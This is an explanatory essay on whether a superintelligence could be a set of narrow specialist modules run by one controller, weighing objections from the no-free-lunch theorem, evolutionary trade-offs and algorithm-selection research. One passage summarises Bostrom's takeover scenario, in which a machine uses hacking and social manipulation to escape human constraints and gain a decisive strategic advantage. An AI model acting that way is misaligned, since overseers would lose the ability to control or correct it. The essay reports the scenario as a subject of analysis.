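# Could a superintelligence be a set of specialised modules under one controller?

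## What is the reply, and whom does it answer?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, and describes how such a system might arise and why people might lose control of it. Critics have objected that no such system could exist, because intelligence is many separate skills and people who specialise in one will outperform anyone who tries to be good at all of them.

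One reply to these critics is that, even if no single mind can excel at everything, a superintelligence could still be a large collection of narrow systems, each excellent at its own kind of task, with one controller that decides which to use. This reply has circulated since at least 2014, largely in online discussions among people who study the risks of AI, and its several versions rest on different assumptions.

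### Performance, whatever the design

Bostrom defined superintelligence by what it can do. James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) gives his definition as a system that outdoes human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's full wording adds that it must do so "greatly". One could test a system by giving it problems from every field that people care about and comparing its results with theirs, without examining how it works inside. One enormous neural network might pass, and so might a set of separate programs, as long as something sent each problem to the right program.

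Passing takes a wide range of abilities and a high level in each. The article *General intelligence* warns against treating breadth and human-level performance as one property, because a mind of very different design might have one without the other. The two are easy to confuse because humans are the only known species whose abilities cover so many kinds of problem. The reply depends on the two being separable, since the high level comes from each specialist and the breadth comes from having a great many of them.

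Bostrom also allowed that a superintelligence could have many parts. His book distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities are modest precedents for the collective form.

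However, the members of a company are complete minds, and the reply depends on much narrower parts. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) compares a single AGI (artificial general intelligence) with a collective of AGIs. Inside a single AGI, one optimisation process has shaped all the modules together, so they fit tightly and work efficiently. Ngo thinks this is why a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. The members of a collective would fit together more loosely, but they could reorganise themselves to share information better, just as people can change how they cooperate more easily than how their brains work. A controller with separately built specialists falls somewhere between the two, because its parts are narrower than the members of a collective but may fit together no better than colleagues do.

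A human being may not be a single thing in the relevant sense either. A commenter on *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* points to the "society of minds" described by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a mind is the joint work of many simple processes. A person may look like one unit from outside and still contain internal discussion and disagreement. If that is right, "one mind" and "many modules" can describe the same system at different levels of detail.

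### Specialists and a controller

In a bathroom renovation, the plumber, the electrician and the tiler are specialists, and each does one kind of job better than a handyman would. The general contractor is the controller, and can be good at that job without being able to solder a joint. The contractor reads the plans, works out which trades are needed, books them in a workable order (pipes and cables before tiles) and checks that each one's work suits the next.

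In a computer system, a specialist (or module) is a subsystem for one narrow kind of task, with its own inputs and outputs. For example, a chess engine takes a position and returns a move, and a route planner takes a map and two addresses and returns a route. The controller reads a problem, decides which specialists to use and in what order, and combines their results.

Integration means making specialists contribute to one plan or answer, which is hard when they produce different kinds of output. A medical diagnosis and a budget have no common unit, for example, but a hospital has to act on both. Donald Hobson argued in a 2025 comment that the world does not come already divided into separate tasks, and that important problems get missed if people cut the work into too many small pieces. In his example, one robot is trained in plumbing and another, separately, in electrical work, and some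 problems defeat them both. A leak that has soaked the wiring behind a wall might be such a problem, because the plumbing robot has not been trained to recognise the electrical danger and the electrical robot cannot stop the water.

### The four objections

The critics include the writer Kevin Kelly, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun. Between them, critics of superintelligence have four different complaints:

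- The scale objection is that intelligence is not one quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.
- The trade-off objection is that getting better at some tasks must make a system worse at others.
- The growth objection, which Fodor raises against Bostrom, is that a collection of separate skills has no single quantity that could feed on itself and grow explosively.
- The competition objection is that specialists built by other people would beat any generalist.

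The scale objection varies in strength. In a list that The New Atlantis quotes, Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues more carefully that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and that even within one domain it may produce a brilliant insight and then an error that few people would make. The paper treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that it is a unified capacity. A defender of the reply can accept all of this. A set of modules could have that breadth without any one number measuring its intelligence, and Bostrom's definition requires only field-by-field comparisons with what people can do.

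The trade-off objection concerns limits on what one system can be, whether or not other systems exist. The competition objection is that a system could be better than every human at every task and still lose at each one to a rival machine that does only that task. Defenders of the reply answer the first objection by pointing out that separate modules need not share the same internal machinery, so tuning one for chess does not affect the one that translates Portuguese. They answer the second by saying that a superintelligence could own specialists too.

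### How the argument developed

Stuart Armstrong's post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) gives an early version of the reply, though it mostly argues the other way. Armstrong observed that AI researchers had been thinking in terms of general intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, but had kept getting narrow successes instead. By 2014 machines had beaten people at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars could steer through traffic, yet none of these systems could do much else. People did not seem fully general to Armstrong either, since a person asked to predict the behaviour of a complicated computing machine picked at random would probably do very badly. So perhaps it is very hard to make anything that performs well across many domains, and a generalist would always perform much worse than a specialist.

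Armstrong then listed three ways that worry might be mistaken. Someone could build a good generalist by networking specialists together, which was Armstrong's own standard picture of how AI becomes dangerous. Someone could build an entity that is very good at programming sub-programs for particular jobs. Or someone could approximate AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Roughly, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup> so that simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so Armstrong wrote of approximating it. Armstrong doubted all three routes but remained convinced that general intelligence was possible.

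Readers developed the second idea in the comments on the post. One suggested that the closest thing to a "general intelligence module" might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not itself be generally intelligent but could generate more specialised modules for particular domains. Humans do something similar when they practise a new skill, but only where the new domain maps easily onto ways of thinking that the brain already has. Another reader asked what to call an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences, and worried that it might be superb at building single-minded machines but terrible at deciding which ones to build. The thread also contains a test for generality. A general intelligence could adapt its weather-prediction module to being socially seductive, which a mere collection of modules could not do.

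The argument returned in disputes over "foom", slang for the scenario in which an AI improves itself far beyond humanity within a very short time. A sceptic can argue that a dedicated chess program should beat a general system that has equal computing power and equally efficient algorithms, because the chess program's designers could optimise everything for chess, while the general system's designers had to compromise for the sake of its other abilities. The same should hold for Go, and perhaps for many tasks other than games. The sceptic can readily grant that the general system has one way around this, which is to run the chess program.

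Defenders of the reply rely mostly on that escape. A superintelligence playing a chess match would probably write a chess algorithm and give it most of its computing power. It would play very slightly worse than the same algorithm running alone, since it would reserve a little power to watch for surprises, such as a riot among the spectators. But the algorithm might still easily beat any chess program designed by humans, because a superintelligence would have written it. The two sides largely agree on how the match would go but disagree about whether a system that wins by running a specialist has really won. Under a performance definition it has, since only the result counts. The competition objection still has some force, though, because that definition does not settle whether a rival with the same computing power would have an equally good specialist.

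If a superintelligence can use a specialist for chess, its builders might make all of it that way, as a well-coordinated set of narrow optimisers (systems that each search for the best solution to one kind of problem). Much of what people call general intelligence might then be the controller's work of analysing a problem, choosing the narrow systems that suit it, ordering them, and connecting each one's output to the next one's input. Because the specialists would mostly run one after another, the system would need much less computing power at any moment than their number suggests.

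### Three versions of the reply

Armstrong's list contains early versions of three proposals, which are easy to confuse because none of them relies on a single mind that excels at everything.

The fixed toolbox is a standing set of specialists plus a controller that chooses among them. In the bathroom example, it corresponds to a contractor with a long list of telephone numbers. Its builders have to foresee what the system will need. The controller can choose the chess engine for a chess match, but for a game nobody thought of, it can only look for the closest specialist it has.

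A tool-builder makes a new specialist when a task needs one. Given the unfamiliar game, it writes or trains a program for that game and then runs it. It could start with very few specialists if it was good at programming and could tell what sort of program the task required. Both the skill acquisition module and the superintelligence that writes its own chess algorithm are tool-builders.

The remaining version relies on one simple training procedure that engineers apply to task after task. They might use it to train a separate specialist for each task, or to train one system on many tasks jointly. AIXI is the extreme case, a single rule for learning and acting in any computable environment. Joint training stretches the word "module", since the finished system may have no identifiable parts. Like the toolbox and the tool-builder, this version rests on the claim that wide ability can come from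 something that is not itself wide. Here the source is a short procedure, and the breadth comes from the tasks and the data.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the reply rests on five claims:

1. Specialists are possible for every important task.
2. A controller can choose among them cheaply.
3. The controller can integrate their outputs into one plan or answer.
4. The system can supply specialists that are missing.
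5. The whole would have the powers that the argument about risk needs.

"Every important task" includes chess and protein folding, which have clear inputs and outputs, but also long-term planning, which needs an accurate model of whatever the plan may affect. "Cheaply" matters because a controller that had to work through each problem itself to pick the right specialist would have little use for the specialist. The versions do not depend equally on all five. A tool-builder constantly has to supply new tools, while a toolbox with a complete stock would never have to. Joint training under a single learning method may leave no separate outputs to integrate.

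The background to the last claim is Bostrom's argument that a machine more intelligent than people would soon develop a set of "cognitive superpowers", which Fodor lists as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. With these it could escape whatever constraints people had placed on it and probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased. If the first four premises hold, a system of specialists could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It wouldn't follow that the system would pursue a goal of its own across all those fields, as the machine in Bostrom's argument does, so someone could accept that it is superintelligent and still doubt that it is dangerous.

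## Does any law forbid a system better than people at everything?

The design of the controller hardly matters if either the scale objection or the trade-off objection holds. The scale objection is that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, so nobody can set out to build such a system. The trade-off objection is that more skill at one task always means less skill at another, so a machine that beats people at chess must be worse than them at some other task. Critics have defended both objections by pointing to how animal and human minds work, and some also cite a mathematical theorem in support of the second.

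### Comparing one skill at a time

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Zoologists know of many differences in how these animals think, but they have no single measurement that would rank them. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but people outdo squirrels at most other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that there is no single scale on which a machine could surpass us.

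The animals show that some minds cannot be ranked against each other. It does not follow that no two minds can be. Suppose that a person and two AI systems have these scores out of ten:

| | Chess | Translation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| System A | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| System B | 9 | 9 | 2 |

System A is better than the person at all three tasks, so any overall score that goes up with each skill will put A ahead, however it weights chess against planning. The columns do not need a common unit either, because A and the person are compared only within each column.

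System B is harder to place because it scores higher than the person on some skills and lower on others. B leads by 20 points to 15 if all three skills count equally, but the person leads by 31 to 28 if planning counts five times as much as each of the others. We can't determine the right weights from facts about B or the person.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel concentrate on cases like B, which is why their form of the scale objection is more careful than Kelly's. They imagine someone who divides all cognitive work into types of task, weights each type and combines the results into one number, perhaps with a formula that heavily penalises incompetence at anything important. This model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another model, about as plausible, could give a very different number.

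The best-known attempt at a single number comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the Hutter of AIXI. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. As in AIXI, simple environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. The formula gives both B and the person a score, so it does put them in order. However, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a different choice of language can change the order, so some of the arbitrariness remains. There is also no general method for calculating K.

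In a 2017 essay now on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel adds that Einstein would score rather low on this measure, because people are very bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels on a television screen that have exactly the same colour.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a profile like A's, so it needs no such formula, but it is still somewhat vague. To say that a system "greatly" exceeds people in a field, one needs some way to judge how far ahead it is. In chess one can count how often each side wins, but political judgement has no obvious equivalent. "Virtually all" tasks is vague too, because it depends on how finely one divides them. A system might translate better than people on average but worse when the text is a rude joke, and this counts as an exception only if translating rude jokes is treated as a separate task. This vagueness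 matters for a system that is slightly ahead of people, but much less for one that is far ahead under almost any division.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep outperforming AI systems at some things as long as those systems are built differently from us. This is a forecast about engineering, and it is less persuasive for modular systems than for single minds, because a builder who finds a field where people still do better can add a specialist module for it.

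Kelly comes close to granting that a set of specialised machines could be better than people at everything. Kelly writes that industrial machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but that no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. A dispatcher who could choose from a warehouse full of machines would outperform the person at every one of those tasks. Kelly's conclusion that "no one entity" will do everything better than we do therefore depends on whether the warehouse and its dispatcher count as one entity, and under a performance definition they do.

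### Why critics expect trade-offs

Kelly thinks a general mind would be like a Swiss-army knife and do many jobs passably but none of them very well, because engineers can never optimise every dimension at once.

Hoel argues from evolution, using the example of a "superorganism" that would be fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives freezing and drying out), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says such a creature could not exist, because a mutation that helps an organism in one environment will often, and perhaps always, harm it in others. Hoel believes the same principle applies to minds, so no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go, match pixels, tell a funny story, bluff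 at poker and plan world domination. As evidence, he cites the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another, and experiments by the AI researcher Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a selection of computer games.

The superorganism must beat the champion of every environment, and Hoel's imagined mind must play perfect Go. These standards are much higher than the one for a superintelligence, which only has to beat people by a wide margin. An organism also has to take its whole body everywhere, so a whale in the desert would still have its blubber. A computer can leave its poker program on the disk while it plays Go.

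A 2017 post by the blogger Kaura, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, reverses the analogy. It describes human civilisation as already something like a superorganism, because people working together have been able to settle almost any interesting place on Earth. Tardigrades might survive a catastrophe that would kill us, but we can clear them from a square kilometre if we want to, which they cannot do to us. People can live in so many places largely because they make equipment for each one, as a tool-builder would.

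Hoel has since added a note to the essay, accepting that individual AI agents do very well at multiple tasks without switching between modules in the way he had described. He expects to see human-level general AI in his lifetime. He still holds that the principle is sound and that true superintelligence is impossible. But he had offered the narrowness of neural networks as "implicit proof" of the principle, and his concession removes much of that evidence.

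The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) states the trade-off objection as a law in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He claims that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. A brain is tiny compared with the world it deals with, so its programs rely on shortcuts that discard nearly all the information, and a shortcut that works for faces will not work for falling rocks. Tooby infers that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, which would count against the version of the reply that relies on a single learning method.

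Yet Tooby's account of how evolution got around the law is very close to the fixed toolbox. Evolution bundled together many narrow programs, which Tooby calls "idiot savants" (a term that many people now find offensive). As the bundle grows, it becomes brilliant at more things and stupid about fewer, although the stupidity never quite disappears. Tooby recommends that engineers do the same, and says the system would need a way to identify the problems on which each program, or combination of programs, does more good than harm. It would also need common formats and translators for programs that store information in different ways, and consistent rules about which program can interrupt which. These requirements correspond to the reply's second and third premises, that choosing between modules takes few resources and that modules can be integrated. So the iron law, if it is true, limits each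 module but doesn't settle how good the bundle can become.

### LeCun, Hassabis and adaptable intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He considers people's sense that they are general an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess. Playing well means exploring a large tree of possible continuations, and people lack both the speed and the memory to do that.

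Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes that brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

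Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, whatever it could do with unlimited resources. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who they say is good at chess only compared with other people.

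Hassabis's argument about unlimited resources does little to show what a real machine could do, so Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point. But their claim doesn't support the view that superintelligence is impossible. If even Carlsen is poor at chess by the standards of machines, then human performance at chess is a low bar, and it may be in other fields too. LeCun appears to accept this. A comment on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so LeCun mostly objects to the word "general".

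Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They think a fixed list of skills is the wrong test because the number of possible skills is unlimited, so nobody could check them all.

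Such an adaptable system is close to the tool-builder, which also produces a new competence when a task requires one. Goldfeder and colleagues even recommend building the strongest available specialists and, where necessary, combining them into systems with coordination designed by engineers. An adaptable system differs from a superintelligence mainly in timing, because it need not be good at everything at once. A slow one might spend a year on each profession and on any given day be worse than people at most of them. One that needed only an hour would be very hard to distinguish from a superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify what makes a task useful, just as Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which domains are "of interest".

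### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, wrote in a 2017 essay that we know "for a fact" that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited a mathematical theorem that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version that people usually cite. It concerns searching. There is a finite set X of points to look at and a finite set Y of values that a point can have. A problem is a function f that gives each point a value, so the number of possible problems is |Y|<sup>|X|</sup>. A search algorithm looks at one point at a time, uses the values it has seen so far to choose the next point, and never looks at the same point twice. Let *d* be any particular list of values that might turn up in the first *m* looks. Then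 for any two algorithms a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>,

Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | f, *m*, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | f, *m*, a<sub>2</sub>)

If you add up an algorithm's chance of seeing a particular list of values across every possible problem, you get the same total for every algorithm. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen, such as the best value so far, therefore has the same average across all problems for every algorithm, including one that chooses points at random.

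The proof works because the values a searcher has already seen don't help it predict the rest. Among all the functions that agree with those values, equal numbers have each possible value at any point the searcher has not yet looked at.

The theorem counts only evaluations of new points, not computing time, so it cannot show that two methods are equally fast. Its result is also an average over every possible function. Wolpert and Macready show that the result holds for some averages that weight functions unequally, but it does not hold for all of them.

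In a small example, three points in a row each have the value 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes", and the aim is to find a "yes". There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible functions, from 000 to 111. Someone who searches from the left finds a "yes" at the first look in four of them (100, 101, 110 and 111), at the second look in two (010 and 011), at the third in one (001) and never in one (000). Searching from the right, or starting in the middle, changes which functions fall into some of these groups, but the counts stay the same.

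Now suppose the three points are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and "yes" means a bottle of milk was sour on that day. Sour milk does not become fresh again, so only four functions can occur: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search from the right starts with Wednesday. If the milk was ever sour, it was sour then, so this search finds a "yes" on the first try whenever there is one. A search from the left finds one on the first try only for 111.

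The totals below leave out 000, where every search fails after three looks.

| Functions | Looks needed from the left | Looks needed from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Possible for milk: 001, 011, 111 | 6 | 3 |
| Impossible for milk: 010, 100, 101, 110 | 5 | 8 |
| All seven | 11 | 11 |

The right-hand search does twice as well on the functions that occur, and all of its offsetting losses are on functions that never occur. Although the theorem is true, it therefore doesn't put the person looking for sour milk at any disadvantage.

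The searcher has to know which way the pattern runs. In a problem where every "yes" comes before every "no", the left-hand search would be the good one. Wolpert and Macready stress that the mere existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. The searcher has to know what the structure is and build it into the method.

### Modules are no exemption

The theorem limits a system of specialists as well as a single mind, even if the system uses the right specialist each time. In the theorem, an algorithm is any rule that uses the values seen so far to choose the next point, and a controller together with all its specialists is one such rule.

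The three-point case shows this too. A controller with a left-hand and a right-hand specialist looks at the leftmost point first and, if the answer is "no", hands the problem to the right-hand specialist. It finds a "yes" at the first look in four of the eight functions, at the second in two, at the third in one and never in the remaining one, as before. On the milk functions it needs five looks in total, which is better than the left-hand specialist's six but worse than the three that the right-hand specialist needs alone.

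Suppose that you run two algorithms on the same problem for a while and then continue with whichever has done better. Wolpert and Macready also show that, averaged over all possible pairs of algorithms, this works no better than continuing with the one that has done worse. This is true for any single problem, however orderly. The same goes for programs that learn from examples. Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, summarising a later paper by Wolpert, reports that picking the candidate with the worst test results does as well as picking the one with the best, unless one makes some further assumption. A controller that chooses a module for its track record therefore relies on an assumption about its modules as well as about the problems.

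Such assumptions are reasonable because the world has a great deal of structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point central to his case in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The charge of an electron is the same today as it was yesterday, and the same on the Moon as on Earth. People can work on the Moon because of this regularity, although nothing in our evolution prepared us for it. An octopus cannot, and a person would also fail in a universe where the future had no relation to the past.

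Almost all functions have no pattern. There are 2<sup>100</sup> functions that give a yes or no at each of a hundred points, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its values. An average over all of them is therefore mostly over noise, which nobody can predict better than chance and nobody needs to. As one reader of Hoel's essay observed, people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem.

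Yudkowsky uses coins to show that one method can be more general than another. A specialist for a coin that comes up heads 73% of the time always predicts heads with probability 0.73. Laplace's rule is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which starts at one half and is close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred flips of this coin. The rule would do just as well with a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time, where the specialist would predict badly. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of about one third for heads.

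The generalist's disadvantage is small. Over 1,000 flips, the probability that Laplace's rule gives to the whole sequence is never less than 1/1,001 of what the best fixed prediction would have given it, which is a loss of at most about 0.7% per prediction. So a specialist can be better than a generalist at its own task and still have almost no advantage once the generalist has had time to learn. This is a toy example, and real tasks can take far longer to learn than the bias of a coin, but it shows that wide ability does not always make a system much worse at individual tasks.

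The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed Chollet's use of the theorem more bluntly. In a 2017 blog post he called the result trivial and wrote that the essay came nowhere near what computer scientists require of an impossibility proof, though in *Quickies* he found some of Chollet's other criticisms valuable. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) gives the version for learning, in which all methods have the same average error over every possible way of labelling the examples. A general AI would have to do well on real-world problems, which are nothing like a uniform sample of all labellings. On Grigoryan's reading, the theorem establishes that every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely. The Legg and Hutter measure has such a bias, since it gives simple environments more weight.

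Hoel grants that the proof covers all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. He treats the theorem as one example of a wider principle in evolution, learning and engineering, rather than resting his case on it. No one has proved the wider principle, so it depends on evidence about real organisms and machines.

### What finite resources cost

Real machines face trade-offs because their memory, computing time and training data are limited. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which a neural network performs worse because it learns several tasks together. This can happen when the tasks compete for the same internal capacity, or when training on one changes the network's settings in a way that harms another. But learning tasks together can also improve performance when they have something in common, so a second skill doesn't necessarily damage the first.

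The paper gives the example of a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry. It predicts that the system would do worse at proteins than AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, unless it "internally recovers specialization" by sending each kind of problem to a part reserved for it. This is a large exception because it describes a controller with modules. The paper's argument against a single undivided generalist therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence built this way.

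Separate modules move the trade-off from inside one network to the storage, memory and computing time of the whole system. Suppose each specialist takes up 10 gigabytes. A thousand of them need 10 terabytes of storage, which one large hard drive can provide, and if they run one at a time, working memory has to hold only one. The computing time needed for training is harder to reduce. A thousand specialists may need a thousand training runs, and computing time used for one is not available for the others.

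Goldfeder and colleagues extend the point about budgets, arguing that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. This is a good argument against a machine that can do literally anything, but the list of tasks that matter to people, though long, is finite. A human brain uses about 20 watts, whereas a data centre that draws a gigawatt could devote 1,000 watts to each of a million tasks at once. A shared budget can therefore still leave each task a large share, though this does not show that the machine would outperform people, because computer chips may do much less thinking per watt than brains do.

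Whether trade-offs protect the human lead therefore depends on how near people are to the limit of what is possible. Kelly asks why we could not already be at the maximum. In reply to Hoel, the reader who mentioned lizards described a boundary where a mind can improve at one thing only by getting worse at another. A mind inside the boundary can improve at everything, and people may be a long way inside. The same reader compared intelligence with speed, since the absolute limit set by the speed of light has not stopped people from building machines that are very fast by human standards. Computer science has such limits too. For example, no method that works by comparing pairs of items can sort N items in fewer than about N log N steps in the worst case. These limits apply equally to people, and nothing about them suggests that they begin at the human level.

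Human savants are only weak evidence that we are near the boundary. In Kaura's account, Hoel argues that raising one mental ability usually lowers others, and points to people who are extraordinary at one thing and severely impaired at others. But such people are rare. Among most people, someone who does well on one kind of mental test will probably do well on others. (Scores on AI benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together.) Some savants also have no notable deficit, which would be odd if their gift required one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention Joseph Straus's proposal to treat savant skills as part of the normal variation in human ability, without assuming an accompanying disability.

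The correlation is not decisive either, because trade-offs could exist within each person and still not show up when one compares people. Households with bigger houses often have bigger cars, although nobody can spend the same money on both, because households differ in income. People may likewise differ in something that helps with many mental tasks at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that a pattern in one species may not hold for other kinds of minds, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who found the links between different human skills rather weak. Still, if everybody were already on the same boundary, anyone better at one thing would have to be worse at something else, and that is not the usual pattern. The evidence fits better with people being some way inside that boundary.

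Many of the known limits on human brains come from biology. A larger brain would need more energy, give off more heat and have trouble getting through the birth canal. Smaller neurons could sit closer together and exchange signals faster, but Kaura reports that those in our cortex are already near the size at which they begin to fire at random. Evolution also selected our ancestors for getting on with a group and having children, which only partly overlaps with being good at science or planning. Birth does not limit the size of a machine, and its designers can give up any ability they don't need.

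Kaura's most useful point for the modular reply is that a trade-off can be temporary. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a person who wants to be more creative for an afternoon can do very little about it. People can choose ways of thinking to suit the task, but only clumsily, and many mental processes are not under voluntary control. An artificial system could turn a module off while it got in the way and turn it on again afterwards. It would then have the drawbacks of each specialisation only while using it, so the iron law would limit what the system could do at a given moment but not over a week.

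This works best when tasks arrive one at a time and the controller can tell them apart. Tooby describes getting halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where the terror of falling conflicted with the need to climb to safety. A system in that position could not switch off either the module that warns of falling or the one that finds the route, because it would need both at once.

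## How well can a controller choose among specialists?

A controller that switches specialists on and off has to pick the right one for each problem. The reply's second premise is that it can do this with little computation. Computer scientists have studied such choices since the 1970s because they often have several programs for the same job, and none is always the fastest.

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) gave the question its standard form. It starts with a set of problems, a set of algorithms that can solve them, and a measure of performance such as running time. When a new problem x arrives, the controller measures some of its features f(x), such as its size, and a selection rule S uses them to pick an algorithm. The aim is to find the rule whose choices, S(f(x)), perform best over the problems likely to come up. The features have to be quick to measure so that choosing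 an algorithm takes little computation.

A controller can also avoid the choice by running several algorithms at once. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) called such a set of algorithms a portfolio. Investors spread their money over many shares so that one bad share will not ruin them, and a computer can spread its time over many algorithms for the same reason. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg found that a portfolio could be better than any of the algorithms in it.

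How much a portfolio gains depends on how the algorithms differ. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2013), first presented in 1997, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman tested several search programs on a puzzle in which each symbol must appear exactly once in every row and column. They ran each program 10,000 times on an empty 20-by-20 grid. One program was the most likely to finish almost at once, and another did better when the search went on longer. With two processors, the best plan was to run the second program on both. With five, replacing one or two of those copies with the first program lowered the average time but made it slightly less predictable. With 20, it was best to run the first program on all of them, because the programs made some choices at random and at least one copy would probably finish quickly by chance.

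When a fifth of the grid was already filled in, the second program was better throughout, so there was no reason to mix the two. A set of specialists is therefore worth having only if they are good at different things, and even then several copies of one specialist may do better than a mixture. Gomes and Selman returned to the subject in *Algorithm portfolios* (2001), which also covers delivery scheduling.

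### The cost of a wrong choice

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of problem and two specialists. Each specialist takes 1 hour on its own kind and 100 hours on the other. A controller that always uses the same specialist will average 50.5 hours per problem. A controller that alternates between them every minute will take 2 hours, because the right specialist needs 1 hour and runs half the time.

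Now suppose that a selector looks at each problem, picks one specialist and leaves it running until it finishes. If the selector is right 95% of the time, it averages

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 hours,

which is almost three times as long as taking turns. To break even, its accuracy *p* must satisfy *p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 2, so it has to be right about 99% of the time.

Taking turns looks much worse when there are many specialists. The table compares the two specialists with a set of 1,000, each taking 1 hour on its own kind of problem and 100 hours on every other kind.

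| Method | Average hours, 2 kinds | Average hours, 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the same specialist | 50.5 | 99.9 |
| Let all the specialists take turns | 2 | 1,000 |
| Use a selector that is right 95% of the time | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Use a selector that is always right | 1 | 1 |

With 1,000 specialists, taking turns is ten times slower than using any one of them for everything, so the controller has to choose among them. Choosing is also harder than with two specialists, because a random guess is right once in 1,000 times instead of half the time. The builders would need examples of all 1,000 kinds of problem to train or test the controller.

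The controller can lose less time to its mistakes by hedging. If the right specialist is among the selector's top two guesses 99% of the time, alternating between those two takes 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.98 hours on average. With only two specialists, the controller could also switch from its first choice to the other after an hour, which would cut the average to 1.05 hours. But switching after an hour works only if the controller knows that the right specialist never needs longer. Real problems vary in difficulty, so a long run may mean that the controller chose badly or just that the problem is hard.

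### SATzilla

SATzilla is the best-known program that selects in this way. It works on the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Given a formula made of true-or-false variables, a SAT solver must find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers translate many practical problems into this form, including scheduling and checking chip designs. A solver that is excellent on some formulas can be far slower than its rivals on others.

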